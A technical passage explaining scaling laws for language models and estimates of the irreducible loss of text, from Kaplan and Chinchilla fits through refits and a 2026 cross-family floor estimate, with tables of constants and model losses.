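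L(N) = (8.8 × 10¹³ / N)^0.076

L(D) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / D)^0.095

L(C) = (3.1 × 10⁸ / C)^0.050

Here N is the number of parameters, D the number of training tokens and C the training compute in petaflop-days. One petaflop-day is 10¹⁵ operations per second for a day, or 8.64 × 10¹⁹ operations. The compute law assumes the best possible split between model size and training length.

A tenfold increase in parameters lowers the loss by 16%, in data by 20% and in compute by 11%, however low the loss already is. The compute law predicts a loss of 1 nat per token at 3.1 × 10⁸ petaflop-days, and 0.1 with 10²⁰ times as much compute. WebText2 averages 4.3 characters per token, so these losses are about 0.34 and 0.03 bits per character. In a fourth formula, which combines parameters and data, the loss also goes to zero if both grow without limit.

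Kaplan and colleagues wrote that the trends must eventually level off because natural language has non-zero entropy. But they saw no sign that their models were approaching the minimum loss and did not know its value, so they left it out of their scaling laws.

### Where the compute and data trends cross

Kaplan and colleagues suggested a rough estimate of the entropy of text, based on a contradiction between two of their laws. They had concluded that extra compute should go mostly into larger models. By their formulas, the best use of an amount of compute C is to train a model with 1.3 × 10⁹ × C^0.73 parameters on 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 tokens. With ten times as much compute, the model would be 5.4 times as large but trained on 1.9 times as many tokens.

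The data law gives the lowest loss that even a very large model could reach with D tokens. Substituting the recommended number of tokens for D turns it into a limit that depends on compute:

L(D(C)) = (5.4 × 10¹³ / (2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27))^0.095 ≈ 2.12 × C^(−0.026)

The compute law can be written as 2.66 × C^(−0.050). It starts higher but falls about twice as fast.

| Compute (petaflop-days) | Parameters | Training tokens | Loss from the compute law | Lowest loss the data law allows |
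|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.3 billion | 20 billion | 2.66 | 2.12 |
| 100 | 37 billion | 69 billion | 2.11 | 1.88 |
| 10,000 | 1.1 trillion | 240 billion | 1.68 | 1.67 |
| 1,000,000 | 31 trillion | 830 billion | 1.33 | 1.49 |

The compute and data laws cross at about 11,000 petaflop-days and 1.67 nats per token. Beyond that point, the compute law predicts a lower loss than the data law allows, so at least one of them must have broken down by then. Kaplan and colleagues rounded the crossing to 10⁴ petaflop-days, 10¹² parameters, 10¹² tokens and 1.7 nats per token. That loss is about 0.57 bits per character, close to Shannon's lower bound of 0.6.

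They then conjectured that if models cannot grow past their size at the crossing without a qualitatively different amount of data, they may by then have extracted all the reliable information in natural language text. In that case, 1.7 nats would be a rough estimate of the entropy per token, and the loss would level off at or before that value.

### How uncertain the estimate is

Kaplan and colleagues called the values at the crossing "highly uncertain" and said they could vary by an order of magnitude in either direction, depending on the exact exponents. The loss is less sensitive than the compute because, under the compute law, a tenfold change in compute changes the loss by only 12%, which gives a range of roughly 1.5 to 1.9 nats.

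Other constants in the same paper move the crossing even further, to a different point for each combination. In the text, Kaplan and colleagues give the data requirement as 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 tokens, about twice the amount in their summary. Their joint fit to model size and data also has an exponent of 0.103 in the data law instead of 0.095.

| Tokens needed | Exponent of the data law | Compute at the crossing (petaflop-days) | Loss (nats per token) | Loss (bits per character) |
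|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 0.095 | 11,000 | 1.67 | 0.56 |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 | 0.095 | 110,000 | 1.49 | 0.50 |
| 2 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.27 | 0.103 | 260,000 | 1.42 | 0.48 |
| 4 × 10¹⁰ × C^0.26 | 0.103 | 3,300,000 | 1.26 | 0.42 |

The lines are nearly parallel, so a small change in either one moves their crossing a long way. The crossing is also far outside the data, since a model with 10¹² parameters would be more than 600 times the size of the largest Kaplan and colleagues trained.

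### Whether the crossing has anything to do with entropy

The crossing is the point where a developer who follows the recommended split runs short of data, and the developer could respond by using more. Even an exact crossing would not show that text has an entropy of 1.7 nats per token, because the data law has no floor either and gives a loss of 1.17 nats with 10 trillion tokens.

Henighan and colleagues, including Kaplan and McCandlish, returned to the problem later in 2020. They pointed out that the two trends are straight lines on logarithmic axes, so they have to intersect. In their image experiments, changing the exponent for the best model size by 5% moved the intersection a great deal.

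Henighan and colleagues also proposed an explanation that does not involve entropy. Larger models learn more from each token the first time they see it. Eventually a single pass over the text would teach a model nearly everything it could learn from that text, and the loss would then follow the slower data law. The blog post *The scaling inconsistency: OpenAI's new insight* compares the training text to a quarry. A bigger model extracts more efficiently, but once it has removed nearly everything, getting more requires a bigger quarry. In the comments, one reader asked whether the data law was supposed to represent the intrinsic entropy. Under Henighan and colleagues' explanation it does not, because the loss keeps falling after the crossing, only more slowly.

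The conjecture also relied on a rule for dividing compute between model size and training tokens that later work revised. Hoffmann, Borgeaud and colleagues (2022), in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models*, found that the two should grow in equal proportion, each by a factor of about 3.2 for ten times the compute. If tokens grow this way from the same 20 billion at one petaflop-day, the data limit falls as C^(−0.0475), almost parallel to the compute law, and the lines cross at about 10³⁹ petaflop-days and 0.03 nats per token. This crossing point is not a serious forecast, because a different split would also have changed the compute law, but it shows how much the figure of 1.7 depended on the split.

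Researchers disagree about why the two groups' recommendations differed. Hoffmann and colleagues attributed much of the difference to the learning-rate schedule, which shrinks the updates to a model's weights during training. Kaplan and colleagues used the same schedule length for every run, which made shorter training look less effective than it was. In *On the origin of neural scaling laws*, Barkeshli, Alfarano and Gromov (2026) reproduced most of the difference with small two-layer models without changing the schedule. The best model size grew as C^0.74 when they left vocabulary parameters out of the model size, as Kaplan and colleagues had, but grew at nearly the same rate as data when they included them.

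### Floors for images and video

For most kinds of data other than text, Henighan and colleagues did fit a floor, once against model size and once against compute.

| Data | Floor from model size (nats per token) | Floor from compute (nats per token) |
|---|---|---|
| Images, 16 × 16 pixels | 2.64 | 2.64 |
| Images, 32 × 32 pixels | 2.20 | 2.21 |
| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, compressed to 256 codes | 3.99 | 4.09 |
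| Images, 64 × 64 pixels, compressed to 1,024 codes | 3.07 | 3.17 |
| Video, 16 compressed frames | 1.01 | 0.95 |
| Language | none fitted | none fitted |

The rows are not comparable with one another, because a token is a single color value in the first two and a code for part of a picture in the next three. Within each row, however, the two floors agree to within about 6%. For the smallest images, Henighan and colleagues also estimated the floor from the amount of training data. For 8 × 8 pixels, they got 599 nats per image from data and 602 from compute. For 16 × 16 pixels, they got 2,013 from data and 2,023 from compute.

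These floors are fairly convincing because some of the models came close to them, which leaves only a short extrapolation to an infinitely large model. According to the fit for 8 × 8 images, a model with a billion parameters has a reducible loss of about 4 nats per image, less than 1% of its total loss.

The results on mathematics problems suggest that not every fitted constant measures entropy. Henighan and colleagues note that each problem has one correct answer, so the entropy of the answer given the question is zero. Yet both of their fits had a constant above zero. They tested these models on harder problems than those in the training data, so part of the constant may come from a failure to generalize that larger models would not fix.

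A small reducible loss can still matter in practice. Henighan and colleagues retrained their 32 × 32 image models to classify pictures. The error rate kept falling along a power law as the models grew, even at sizes where the original loss had nearly flattened. Kaplan and colleagues had anticipated this with a thought experiment in which every training text gains a string of random tokens. The loss would rise by a constant, and the distance from this artificial floor would measure performance better than the loss itself.

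Henighan and colleagues could not estimate a floor for language. They instead fitted pure power laws to results from OpenAI's 2020 language model GPT-3 and its smaller versions, with exponents of 0.070 for model size and 0.048 for compute.

### Why a floor is hard to see from far above it

If the loss is L = E + A/N^α, then the slope of the curve on logarithmic axes is

−α × (L − E)/L

When L is much larger than E, the fraction is close to 1 and the curve is almost straight. For example, with a floor of 0.5 nats, the fraction falls only from 0.88 to 0.80 as the loss falls from 4 nats to 2.5. A straight line with a slightly smaller exponent fits such data well. For the 8 × 8 images, where a billion-parameter model has a loss of 3.14 and the floor is 3.12, the fraction is below 0.01 and the curve is visibly flat.

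Even a high floor can go unnoticed if the runs cover a limited range. The blog post *A Quick Note on AI Scaling Asymptotes* compares Kaplan's compute law with the Chinchilla law of 2022, which has a constant of 1.69. The formulas in the post give these losses:

| Compute (operations) | Kaplan's law, no floor | Chinchilla law, floor of 1.69 |
|---|---|---|
| 10¹⁹ | 2.96 | 3.00 |
| 10²⁰ | 2.64 | 2.61 |
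| 10²¹ | 2.35 | 2.34 |
| 10²² | 2.10 | 2.14 |
| 10²⁴ | 1.67 | 1.91 |
| 10³⁰ | 0.83 | 1.72 |

From 10¹⁹ to 10²² operations, the curves differ by at most 0.05 nats. Kaplan and colleagues estimated that chance alone changes the loss of a training run by about 0.02. The two laws come from different texts and tokenizers, so their levels match partly by luck, but their shapes really are similar. Much smaller runs would separate the curves, which give 4.2 and 5.5 nats at 10¹⁶ operations, but very small models may not follow the same formula as large ones. Kaplan and colleagues left single-layer networks out of their compute fit because the trend had a conspicuous lump at the transition to two-layer networks.

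A pure power law is adequate for many purposes within the measured range. *Scaling Beyond Masked Diffusion Language Models* (2026) still uses one to compare types of language model. Barkeshli and colleagues object that the curve should bend on logarithmic axes and that leaving out the constant term makes the exponents too small.

GPT-3 soon provided a test within a factor of three of the crossing. It has 175 billion parameters and trained on 300 billion tokens, which took about 3,600 petaflop-days of compute. Henighan and colleagues' compute law for language gives a loss of 1.73 nats at that point. If the floor were 1.7 nats, the curve there would have only about 2% of its original slope. But *Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (2020), which introduced GPT-3, reports "only a slight (if any) departure from the power-law". The comparison is not exact, because GPT-3's training text was slightly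 different and its context was twice as long. Henighan and colleagues estimated that these differences change the loss by less than 2%, or about 0.03 nats. The result still counts against a floor as high as 1.7 nats for this kind of text.

A clearer sign of a bend appeared in *Scaling Language Models* (2021), which describes Gopher, a DeepMind model with 280 billion parameters. On several sets of test texts, models with 417 million to 7.1 billion parameters followed a nearly straight line, but Gopher deviated noticeably. Its developers could not tell whether the trend was bending or Gopher had not trained for long enough. On PG-19, a collection of books, the straight line still seemed to hold. Hoffmann and colleagues later estimated that the best model for Gopher's compute would have been a quarter of the size and trained on four times as much text, so at least part of the deviation probably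 came from too little training.

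## The Chinchilla floor of 1.69 and its correction to 1.82

Hoffmann and colleagues added the constant that Kaplan's formulas lacked. They were studying how to divide compute between model size and training data, and one of their three methods gave an estimate of 1.69 nats per token for the floor. Two years later, other researchers found that the fitting program had stopped too early. They repeated the fit on part of the same data and got 1.82.

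### The three-term formula

The formula gives the loss of a model with N parameters trained on D tokens:

L(N, D) = E + A/N^α + B/D^β

Hoffmann and colleagues derived the 1.69 floor by splitting a model's loss into three parts. The first, E, is the loss of an ideal predictor, which they wrote "should correspond to the entropy of natural text". The second is the extra loss of the best possible Transformer with N parameters. The third is the further loss from training for a limited number of steps on a limited amount of text.

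This split is true by definition, but the formula also assumes that the second part depends only on N, that the third depends only on D, and that both shrink as power laws. The theoretical results that Hoffmann and colleagues cite, some of them for two-layer networks, suggest exponents of about 1/2, but their own fit gave 0.34 for model size and 0.28 for data. The power-law form is therefore a reasonable guess about large Transformers rather than a derived result, and the estimated floor depends on it.

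"Natural text" here means MassiveText, DeepMind's training collection. The training tokens were 45% web pages, 30% books, 10% C4, 10% news, 4% code and 1% Wikipedia. The ideal predictor in the derivation uses only a limited number of preceding tokens, so E is an estimate of the entropy floor for this mixture at this context length. It is measured in nats per token of DeepMind's tokenizer and must be converted to bits per byte before it can be compared with Shannon's figures.

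The data came from over 400 training runs, with models ranging from under 70 million to over 16 billion parameters, trained on 5 billion to over 400 billion tokens. Hoffmann and colleagues used the smoothed training loss instead of a separate test loss. This is a fair measure because no run used up the whole collection, so the models were mostly predicting text they hadn't seen before.

To find the five constants, they compared the logarithm of each predicted loss with the logarithm of the observed loss. If the difference for a run is z, its penalty is the Huber loss:

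z²/2 if |z| ≤ δ, and δ(|z| − δ/2) otherwise

with δ = 0.001. Errors of more than about 0.1% therefore count roughly in proportion to their size. A 10% error counts about ten times as much as a 1% error, whereas a squared penalty would count it a hundred times as much. Hoffmann and colleagues reported that larger values of δ made the formula follow the small runs too closely and predict the large ones poorly. They minimized the penalty with L-BFGS, a standard method that improves a set of constants step by step, and started it from a grid of different values to avoid getting stuck in a poor solution.

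### Recovering the losses from a figure

In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu, Erdil and colleagues at the research organization Epoch AI tried to repeat this fit using losses they reconstructed from one of DeepMind's published figures. Each dot in the figure represents a run. Its position shows the run's compute and model size, and its color shows the loss. They extracted the position and color of every dot from the image file and matched the colors to the scale beside the plot.

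The scale has 256 colors, spaced logarithmically from a loss of 2.00 to 5.00. Each step changes the loss by about 0.36%, which is 0.007 nats at a loss of 2 and 0.018 nats at a loss of 5. Besiroglu and colleagues estimate the precision at about 0.01. The model sizes are also slightly uncertain because the vertical axis has labels but no tick marks.

Besiroglu and colleagues recovered 245 runs and left five out of their main fit. These five had fewer than 0.4 training tokens per parameter, and some larger models in the same group had losses up to 70% higher than other models with similar compute. The researchers could not explain the higher losses. The other 240 runs gave the constants below.

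| Constant | Original fit | Refit | Standard error of the refit |
|---|---|---|---|
| E | 1.6934 | 1.8172 | 0.03 |
| A | 406.4 | 482.01 | 124.58 |
| α (model size) | 0.3392 | 0.3478 | 0.02 |
| B | 410.7 | 2085.43 | 1293.23 |
| β (data) | 0.2849 | 0.3658 | 0.02 |

Besiroglu and colleagues estimated the standard errors by bootstrapping. They drew 240 runs at random from their 240, allowing repeats, refitted the formula, and did this 4,000 times to see how much the constants varied. The two floors differ by 0.124 nats, or about four standard errors, and the data exponents also differ by about four standard errors. The constants for model size, A and α, hardly changed relative to their uncertainty.

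### Two errors in the original fit

The published formula fitted the reconstructed losses badly for two separate reasons. One was that the paper rounds the data exponent to 0.28, while comments in its source files give 0.2849. This small difference matters because the exponent applies to a very large number. For 100 billion tokens, rounding multiplies the data term by (10¹¹)^0.0049, making it about 13% too large. Without rounding, the term is about 0.30 nats, so the predicted loss is about 0.04 nats too high.

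Restoring the missing digits removes most of the visible misfit. Besiroglu and colleagues compared the fits by log likelihood, which is higher when the observed losses are more probable under the formula. The log likelihood rose from 562 with the rounded constants to 838 with the full ones. But their own fit reached 880, and a gap of 42 is far too large to be chance if the formula is right and its errors are random. Rounding also does not explain the change in the floor, because 1.6934 rounds to 1.69.

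The floor changed because of an error in the optimization. Hoffmann and colleagues averaged the Huber losses over the runs instead of adding them up. With δ = 0.001, an error of 1% has a penalty of only about 0.00001. The average over 400 such runs is also 0.00001, whereas the sum is 0.004. Optimizers of this kind stop when further steps improve the result by less than a set threshold, and on the smaller scale even a worthwhile improvement can fall below it. The program therefore stopped before it had found the best constants.

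The early stopping also explains why the original paper reported such a narrow confidence interval. Hoffmann and colleagues found that the best model size grows as C^a and gave an 80% interval for a of 0.454 to 0.455. Besiroglu and colleagues got an interval about 50 times as wide and calculated that an interval as narrow as the original would take around 600,000 training runs. During bootstrapping, the original program barely moved the constants from their starting values, so every resample gave nearly the same answer.

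After the first version of the replication appeared, the original team confirmed that averaging had caused the early stop. Sebastian Borgeaud, one of the team's lead authors, also confirmed that this had made the intervals too narrow. However, the 1.82 estimate is still based on the 240 runs, out of more than 400, that Besiroglu and colleagues could read from the figure.

The refit also agrees better with DeepMind's other two methods, which found the best model size for each amount of compute without using the three-term formula and led to the rule of about 20 training tokens per parameter. At the compute of the final Chinchilla model, the original constants imply about 70 tokens per parameter and the refit about 20. This is evidence that the refit has the right balance between the size and data terms. Because neither of the other methods uses E, the agreement supports the new floor only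 indirectly, through the data exponent.

Both sets of constants remain in use. For example, *Active Budget Allocation for Efficient Scaling Law Estimation via Surrogate-Guided Pruning* (2026) lists both as sources of synthetic training results.

### A model with 70 billion parameters

DeepMind used its results to train Chinchilla, with 70 billion parameters and 1.4 trillion tokens. In the original fit, the formula gives

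L = 1.6934 + 406.4/(7 × 10¹⁰)^0.3392 + 410.7/(1.4 × 10¹²)^0.2849

The refit uses its own constants with the same model size and number of tokens. The terms below are in nats per token and may not add up exactly because of rounding.

| Part of the loss | Original fit | Refit |
|---|---|---|
| Floor, E | 1.693 | 1.817 |
| Model-size term | 0.085 | 0.081 |
| Data term | 0.142 | 0.075 |
| Predicted loss | 1.921 | 1.974 |
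| Reducible loss | 0.227 | 0.157 |

The predicted losses differ by less than 3%, but the reducible loss is about 30% smaller in the refit. Almost all of that difference comes from the data term, which falls by nearly half. With unlimited data, a model of this size would reach a loss of 1.78 under the original constants and 1.90 under the refit. Forecasts of progress based on the distance to the floor will therefore be quite different under the two fits.

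This example is also an extrapolation, because Chinchilla has more than four times as many parameters as the largest model in the fit and about three times as many training tokens as the longest run. For a model well inside the measured range, with 1 billion parameters and 20 billion training tokens, both fits predict a loss of 2.53, differing by less than 0.001.

### Why the floor and the data exponent move together

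The two fits agree closely within the data because a higher floor and a steeper data term largely cancel. The model-size term is nearly the same in both, so the cancellation is clearest in E + B/D^β, the loss that an infinitely large model would reach with D tokens. Besiroglu and colleagues also published a fit that includes the five outliers, with E = 1.89, B = 12,530 and β = 0.452.

| Training tokens | Original fit (β = 0.285) | Refit, 240 runs (β = 0.366) | Refit, 245 runs (β = 0.452) |
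|---|---|---|---|
| 5 billion | 2.40 | 2.41 | 2.41 |
| 20 billion | 2.17 | 2.17 | 2.17 |
| 100 billion | 2.00 | 2.01 | 2.02 |
| 500 billion | 1.88 | 1.93 | 1.95 |
| 1.4 trillion | 1.84 | 1.89 | 1.93 |
| Unlimited | 1.69 | 1.82 | 1.89 |

At 5 to 20 billion tokens, the three curves are within 0.01 nats of each other, about the precision of the color scale. They are 0.07 nats apart at 500 billion tokens and 0.20 nats apart at the limit.

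The exponent determines how much improvement is left after the longest run. Each tenfold increase in data shrinks the data term to 52% of its previous value in the original fit, 43% in the refit with 240 runs, and 35% in the refit with 245. If the term shrinks slowly, much improvement remains and the floor must be low, whereas if it shrinks quickly, the curve is already nearly flat and the floor must be just below the last measurements. As with the curves for context length, the measured range, here a hundredfold increase in tokens, is too short to tell the two cases apart reliably.

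A small change in the exponent β also requires a large change in the coefficient B to keep a similar fit, because B is the value of the data term for a model trained on a single token, billions of times less data than any run used. B therefore has a standard error of 1,293 in the main refit, more than half its value. With the outliers included, its standard error is 61,650, about five times the estimate of 12,530, although the uncertainty in E rises only from 0.03 to 0.044.

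### Sensitivity to which runs are included

Including or excluding five of the 245 runs changes the estimated floor by 0.07 nats, more than twice its stated standard error. Bootstrapping measures how much E varies under random resampling of a chosen set of runs, but not how much it depends on the choice of set. The interval within two standard errors of the main refit is about 1.76 to 1.88, which narrowly excludes the estimate from all 245 runs.

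There is a reasonable case for leaving out the five runs, because they had far too little data for their size and Besiroglu and colleagues found that the formula describes the other runs well. But no clear boundary separates runs that are exceptions to the formula from runs that show it is wrong. Hoffmann and colleagues had already noticed that runs with fewer than 10²¹ operations fitted worse than larger ones, and that small and large runs implied different trends for the best model size.

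Later researchers also excluded runs. In *Neural Scaling Universality*, Liu and Gore (2026) argue that the data exponent should always be about 1/3 because of the way language models turn their internal scores into probabilities. They set it to 1/3 in their fit and excluded runs with very little data, arguing that these models had not trained long enough to follow the law. In an earlier paper, *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* (2026), Liu, Gore and two co-authors fitted 203 runs and found a lower data exponent. They also tracked how the exponents changed as they left out more of the runs with the highest losses.

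| Runs used | Fitted data exponent | Source |
|---|---|---|
| 245 | 0.452 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 240 | 0.366 | Besiroglu and colleagues |
| 203 | 0.30 | *Inverse Depth Scaling From Most Layers Being Similar* |

The last row is not strictly comparable with the others, because its formula has separate terms for a model's width and depth. Still, the direction makes sense, because runs with very little data have unusually high losses. Including them makes the loss seem to fall steeply at first and then flatten, and fitting that curve requires a large exponent and a high floor.

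The floor changes less than the range of exponents suggests. If we keep the 240-run refit's losses at 5 billion and 500 billion tokens and change only the exponent and the constants that go with it, an exponent of 1/3 gives a floor of about 1.79, and an exponent of 0.30 gives about 1.77. Both are within two standard errors of 1.82. The original exponent of 0.2849 gives 1.75, which is still above the original floor of 1.69.

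Liu and Gore say that the exponents of 0.28 and 0.37 are both close to 1/3. This agreement is less impressive than it sounds because 0.28 came from the program that stopped early. They also excluded runs that do not follow the expected law, which makes the law easier to confirm. The 203-run fit did pass a basic test of stability. A fit to a random 80% of the runs had an average error of 0.41% on those runs and 0.40% on the rest. This shows that the formula isn't overfitted within the measured range, but a random split cannot test the extrapolation to unlimited data.

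### Parameter counts and the shape of the formula

The floor can also trade off against the model-size exponent. Schaeffer, Levi and colleagues (2025) found in *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* that the parameter counts in DeepMind's paper do not match the models' described dimensions. A standard formula gives counts 3.6% to 15.2% lower. The team refitted the reconstructed losses with the reported counts, the standard formula's counts, and counts from another formula that nearly reproduces the reported ones. None of the five constants changed significantly.

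They then altered the counts on purpose. Multiplying every count by the same number barely changed the floor, because A changes to compensate. Adding the same number to every count had a larger effect, because it changes a small model's count by a much larger proportion than a large model's. As the added number rose from about −40 million to +40 million, the model-size exponent rose from 0.199 to 0.481 and the floor from 1.565 to 1.897.

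These are extreme cases. Subtracting 40 million parameters leaves the smallest model, which has 42 million, with only about 2 million. But researchers disagree about whether to count the parameters that encode the vocabulary. DeepMind's smallest model, with a vocabulary of 32,168 tokens and a width of 512, has about 16 million of these, nearly 40% of its total, compared with about 1% for the largest models. How researchers count the parameters of small models can therefore shift an estimate of the entropy of text.

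The three-term formula may also have the wrong shape. Barkeshli and colleagues compared it with two flexible methods, a small neural network and kernel regression, which estimates the loss at one point from the losses at nearby points. For each of 20 random splits, they fitted each method to 80% of the 245 runs and tested it on the rest. Both flexible methods predicted the held-out losses better than the formula. The results also suggested that the data exponent varies with model size, whereas the formula uses one exponent for all models. The flexible methods do not provide an alternative floor, because they have no term for the loss at infinite size. But their better predictions mean that some of the formula's errors are systematic, and such errors can shift E by more than its standard error indicates.

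### Equally good fits with different floors

Besiroglu and colleagues corrected a program that had stopped too early, but even a program that runs to the end can miss the best answer. The total penalty has several low points, so the result can depend on where the search begins. Mlodozeniec and Frei (2026), in *Ambiguous Fits*, developed a search that can show how close a fit is to the best possible one. They rewrote the formula so that raising any constant raises every predicted loss. Within any range of constants, setting them all to their lowest or highest values therefore gives the limits on every prediction. The search can discard a range if even the most favorable prediction for each run gives a worse total penalty than the best fit found so far. It then splits the remaining ranges and repeats the test.

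Mlodozeniec and Frei applied the usual procedure to four collections of training runs, including the reconstructed Chinchilla data. With a grid close to the original one, the penalty exceeded the minimum by 2% to 180%. They averaged the Huber losses and left most of the program's settings at their defaults, so part of this excess may come from the same kind of early stopping that affected the original fit.

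They then looked for other constants that fitted the data at least as well as the usual result. At 300 times the largest measured compute, the most extreme of these fits differed in the compute needed to reach a given loss by a factor of 14 in one collection and 146 in another, with the other two in between. These ranges somewhat overstate the ambiguity of the data, because when the usual result is far from the minimum, many mediocre fits can match it. Better optimization does not necessarily solve the problem, though. In a synthetic example with a simpler, three-constant formula, two fits within 1% of the minimum penalty still differed by a factor of 75. Mlodozeniec and Frei could not do the same calculation for the five-constant formula because it would have taken too much computing time.

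*Skaling* (2026) describes the floor, E, as "only weakly identified" and proposes fitting the other constants without it. The method first fits the size and data terms to differences in loss between pairs of runs. If one run has a loss of 2.60 and another 2.40, E cancels out of the difference of 0.20. The method then subtracts the fitted terms from each run's loss and takes the median of what remains as the floor. On two collections of runs, this reduced most of the three-term formula's errors in predicting losses outside the fitted range. The estimated floor still depends on the exponents, however. If the fitted data term shrinks too slowly, the method subtracts too much from every loss, and the estimate comes out too low.

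## A floor fitted in 2026 across families of open models

Hoffmann and colleagues' floor comes from one group's training runs and shifts with the choice of runs. In a 2026 preprint, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues instead fitted several families of models at once, requiring the same floor for all of them. They estimated a floor of 0.317 nats per byte, or 0.458 bits, for recent English web text. The estimate was a by-product of their research on how much language models disagree with one another.

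### Why a study of disagreement needed a floor

If developers train the same model several times from different random starting weights, the copies make somewhat different predictions. Combining their predictions usually lowers the loss. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues call this improvement the spread, and define it as the average loss of the individual models minus the loss of the combined prediction. They didn't need a floor to calculate the spread, but they did need one to work out how much of a model's reducible loss the spread accounts for.

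For example, three models with 9.7 billion parameters had an average loss of 0.446 nats per byte, with a spread of 0.016 after adjusting for the small number of models. With a floor of 0.317, their reducible loss is 0.129 and the spread is 13% of it. With a floor of 0.260, the spread is 9% of the reducible loss.

The preprint's main finding is that this share grows with model size. When its authors fitted the share directly, this held in all five families of public models for any floor above about 0.204 nats per byte, so they didn't need a precise value. Some of their other predictions are far more sensitive to the floor. One is how large two Pythia models must be before their combined prediction beats that of a single model twice the size trained on the same data. Across their range of plausible floors, that size varies from 2.9 trillion to 1.6 quadrillion parameters per model.

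### The test text and the models

The test text comes from Common Crawl, a public archive of web pages. Paris, Nagel and colleagues (2026) report in *August 2026 Crawl Archive Now Available* that the August crawl collected 2.14 billion pages and included 0.7 billion addresses that no earlier crawl had visited. Most of the pages were therefore at addresses crawled before, and some of their text was probably old. To reduce overlap with training data, Ravanbakhsh and colleagues kept only pages containing a date from June to August. They also filtered for long English prose and took one document from each group of web domains. They caution that these pages can still include older quotations and standard notices.

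The final sample was 96 documents, each cut to about 1,000 tokens. The first 64 tokens of each served only as context. For the Pythia models, this left 92,160 predictions covering 432,878 bytes, with an average context of about 540 tokens. The estimated floor applies to predictors with that much context.

The floor estimate uses 28 settings, each a group of two or more models of the same or similar size. Each group's average loss counts as one observation.

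| Family | Settings | Models per setting | Parameters |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pythia | 3 | 8 to 10 | 70 million to 405 million |
| DataDecide, trained on C4 | 5 | 3 | 76 million to 1.3 billion |
| DataDecide, trained on Dolma | 4 | 3 | 191 million to 1.3 billion |
| Qwen2.5 and Qwen3 | 5 | 2 | 543 million to 14.8 billion |
| Delphi | 11 | 3 | 447 million to 9.7 billion |

These families use different tokenizers, but they can share a floor measured per byte. *Byte Language Models* proves that a text source has the same total entropy under any tokenizer that allows exact recovery of the original bytes. Under such a tokenizer, each text corresponds to exactly one token sequence, which has the same probability as the text, so the total entropy doesn't change. The models' training data doesn't affect the floor either.

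The amount of training data affects whether a family would ever reach the floor. All the Pythia models trained on 300 billion tokens, so even an infinitely large one would still have some loss due to limited data. This effect can be large. For the preprint's own byte-level models, which trained on 8.5 billion bytes each, the fitted curve levels off at 0.657 nats per byte as size increases, although the assumed floor for that text is 0.411. The effect should be much smaller for Pythia, which had over 100 times as much data, and the larger DataDecide and Delphi models trained on more data than the smaller ones. Still, a formula based only on model size could put the shared floor too high.

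### Profiling the floor

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues modeled the loss of each family as

L(N) = E + A/N^α + c/N^γ

where N is the number of parameters and the last term is the spread. They fitted the spread first, since it doesn't depend on the floor, and then kept that term fixed. In the second step, they fitted one value of E for all the families and separate values of A and α for each. This gave 11 constants for 28 observations.

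They used profiling to see which other floors were plausible. They fixed E at a candidate value, refitted the other ten constants, and recorded how well the formula matched the losses. They repeated this for many candidates and kept those that fitted almost as well as the best one.

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues measured error as the weighted sum of squared differences between the logarithms of predicted and observed losses. They kept every floor for which this sum was at most about 26% above its minimum. Several floors can meet this threshold because, as in the Chinchilla fits, the other constants change to compensate for a different floor.

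| Shared floor for recent web text | Nats per byte | Bits per byte |
|---|---|---|
| Lowest value kept | 0.260 | 0.375 |
| Best fit | 0.317 | 0.458 |
| Highest value after the cap | 0.334 | 0.481 |
| Highest value before the cap | 0.352 | 0.508 |

The cap is the loss of DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base, an open model from the Chinese company DeepSeek, which is 0.3337 nats per byte on the same documents. If the model had not seen those documents in training, its loss is an upper bound on the floor, and higher estimates of the floor can be discarded. The cap removes the top fifth of the range. No comparable measurement exists to check the lower end, which depends entirely on the extrapolation.

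The 26% threshold comes from a standard statistical test. It would give a 95% confidence interval if the errors were independent, roughly normal and equally variable after weighting. Ravanbakhsh and colleagues describe the result only as a sensitivity range. The range leaves out uncertainty about the spread, variation from the choice of documents and random seeds, and systematic errors, such as those from fitting a formula of the wrong shape.

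The floor remains uncertain even when a scaling law accurately predicts the loss of larger models. According to *delphi 3e20 6.7Bparams 7Btokens*, a model page from Marin, the project that developed Delphi, a scaling law fitted to smaller Delphi models predicted the final loss of the largest one to within 0.2%. That model has 25 billion parameters and took 300 times as much compute as the runs used to make the forecast. This is good evidence that the trend continues over that range, but weaker evidence of the floor's value.

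### Losses that large models have already reached

Ravanbakhsh and colleagues also measured the losses of seven larger models that were not part of the floor fit. They tested five of them on a second sample of 96 documents from C4, which comes from a 2019 web crawl. All of these are base models, meaning their developers had not yet trained them to act as assistants.

| Model | C4 (nats per byte) | Recent text (nats per byte) | Recent text (bits per byte) |
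|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-72B | 0.479 | 0.395 | 0.570 |
| GLM-4.5-Air-Base | 0.451 | 0.385 | 0.555 |
| DeepSeek-V3.1-Base | 0.442 | 0.374 | 0.539 |
| DeepSeek-V3-Base | 0.430 | 0.366 | 0.527 |
| GLM-4.5-Base | 0.417 | 0.353 | 0.509 |
| Kimi-K2-Base | not tested | 0.340 | 0.491 |
| DeepSeek-V4-Pro-Base | not tested | 0.334 | 0.481 |

The best result on recent text, 0.481 bits per byte, is well below the 0.71 of the best enwik9 compressor. However, the texts differ, and the compressor's figure includes the size of the program. All five models tested on both samples did better on recent text, even though C4 is more likely to be in their training data. The recent documents therefore seem easier to predict, which makes it hard to detect memorization by comparing the two columns.

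The measured losses also suggest that De Giuli's limits for C4 are too high to be the entropy of web text. His fits gave limits of 0.71 to 0.84 bits per character, but Qwen2.5-72B's loss on C4 is 0.69 bits per byte with at most about 1,000 tokens of context. De Giuli extrapolated to unlimited context using models with roughly 1 to 8 billion parameters, so his limits include whatever those models fail to learn. The shared floor is an extrapolation to unlimited model size with limited context. The two C4 samples also differ, since De Giuli's data came from long pages.

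Web prose is also only one kind of text. On Uncheatable Eval's *LLM Compression Leaderboard (Base Model)*, where lower scores are better, Google's gemma-4-31B scores 3.084 on C++ code, 7.531 on BBC news and 9.130 on English fan fiction.

### An earlier C4 floor that newer models have passed

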